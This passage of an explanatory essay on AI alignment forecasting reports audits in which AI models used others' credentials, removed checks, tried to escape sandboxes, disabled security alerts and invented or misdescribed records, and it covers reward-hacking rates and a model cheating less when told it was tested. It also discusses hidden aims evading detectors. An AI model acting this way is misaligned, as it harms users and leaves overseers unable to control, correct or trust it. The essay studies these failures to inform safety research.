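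If Christiano and Marks are right, weaker systems should show some of the faults that would be disastrous in stronger ones. OpenAI has found examples by having other AI agents search for bad behavior using large amounts of computing power. According to Infobae, models in these 2026 audits used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that stood in their way, and invented records without telling the user. Some tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. In a separate case inside the company, an agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's request not to send messages as covering them too.

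The people responsible for these systems could still investigate and correct them. The failures also involved behavior that matters for a takeover, such as exceeding permissions, escaping restrictions and disabling oversight. This supports the view that warnings can come early. But most of these models seem to have been trying to finish ordinary tasks, and correcting them may not show how to correct a model that deliberately waits for a better opportunity.

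OpenAI can turn a known failure into a fixed test for later models. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) explains that the company uses such tests to compare model generations, notice when an old problem returns, and check whether a fix worked. It combines these tests with the audits and monitoring of real use. OpenAI says it wants its models to behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test".

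UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company, of how often models reward hack, a well-known fault. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. This gap suggests that high rates are avoidable.

It doesn't show how much of a low cheating rate would hold outside a test. Fable 5.2 was also among the best performers, and its cheating fell by four fifths when peralice told it about the test. On another set of tests, peralice had at first found so little cheating by the model that it seemed Anthropic might have solved the problem. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed some of its solutions.

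### Predictions that could narrow the dispute

The existing results are consistent with both optimism and pessimism about alignment. A failure in a weak model may be a useful early warning or a sign that alignment is hard, and a success may be progress or a model behaving well because it is being tested. Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often count bad behavior as evidence for their view without counting good behavior against it.

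Predictions made in advance would be more informative. For example, researchers could study how often three generations of a model exceed their permissions, then publish a forecast for the fourth before anyone has tested it. They could also forecast what happens when the same model moves from a copy of a company's computers to the real ones, with limits that keep any damage repairable. Testing the two changes separately would show whether the effects of greater capability or of wider access are harder to predict.

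If the forecast was 1% and the real rate was 8%, the researchers would have overestimated how well their lessons transfer, but in a case where they could recover from the mistake. A long series of accurate forecasts, including some for unusually large increases in capability, would support Carlsmith and Marks's view. The series would be most persuasive if skeptics had helped choose what to forecast.

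Even a perfect series of tests with rising stakes would leave out the last step, where a failure could not be corrected. Yudkowsky writes that you can't find out whether someone is trustworthy with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. Lending them a thousand and then a million would expose a person who gives in to growing temptation, but someone waiting for the billion would repay every smaller loan. An AI with a hidden aim could likewise behave well until the last step, so observing its behavior before then would not be enough.

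Researchers would therefore also need a way to detect such an aim inside the AI, and they would have to be careful how they used it. Suppose 20% of newly trained models have a hidden aim, and a detector catches 90% of these without raising false alarms. If developers discard every model that fails and train a new one independently, the chance that a model which passes has a hidden aim is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.1}{0.8+0.2\times 0.1}\approx 2.4\%$$

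If they instead train each model until it passes, models with a hidden aim may learn to hide it from the detector. In the worst case all of them pass, and the chance is still 20%. Carlsmith likewise thinks using a detector to check models is much safer than using it to train them, although repeated checking can also select for models that hide their aims well.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay hoped that looking inside AI systems would catch problems before it was too late. Another replied that the company would carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up. Developers could reduce this risk by deciding before a test which results would make them withhold greater access, and by letting an outsider check whether they followed through.
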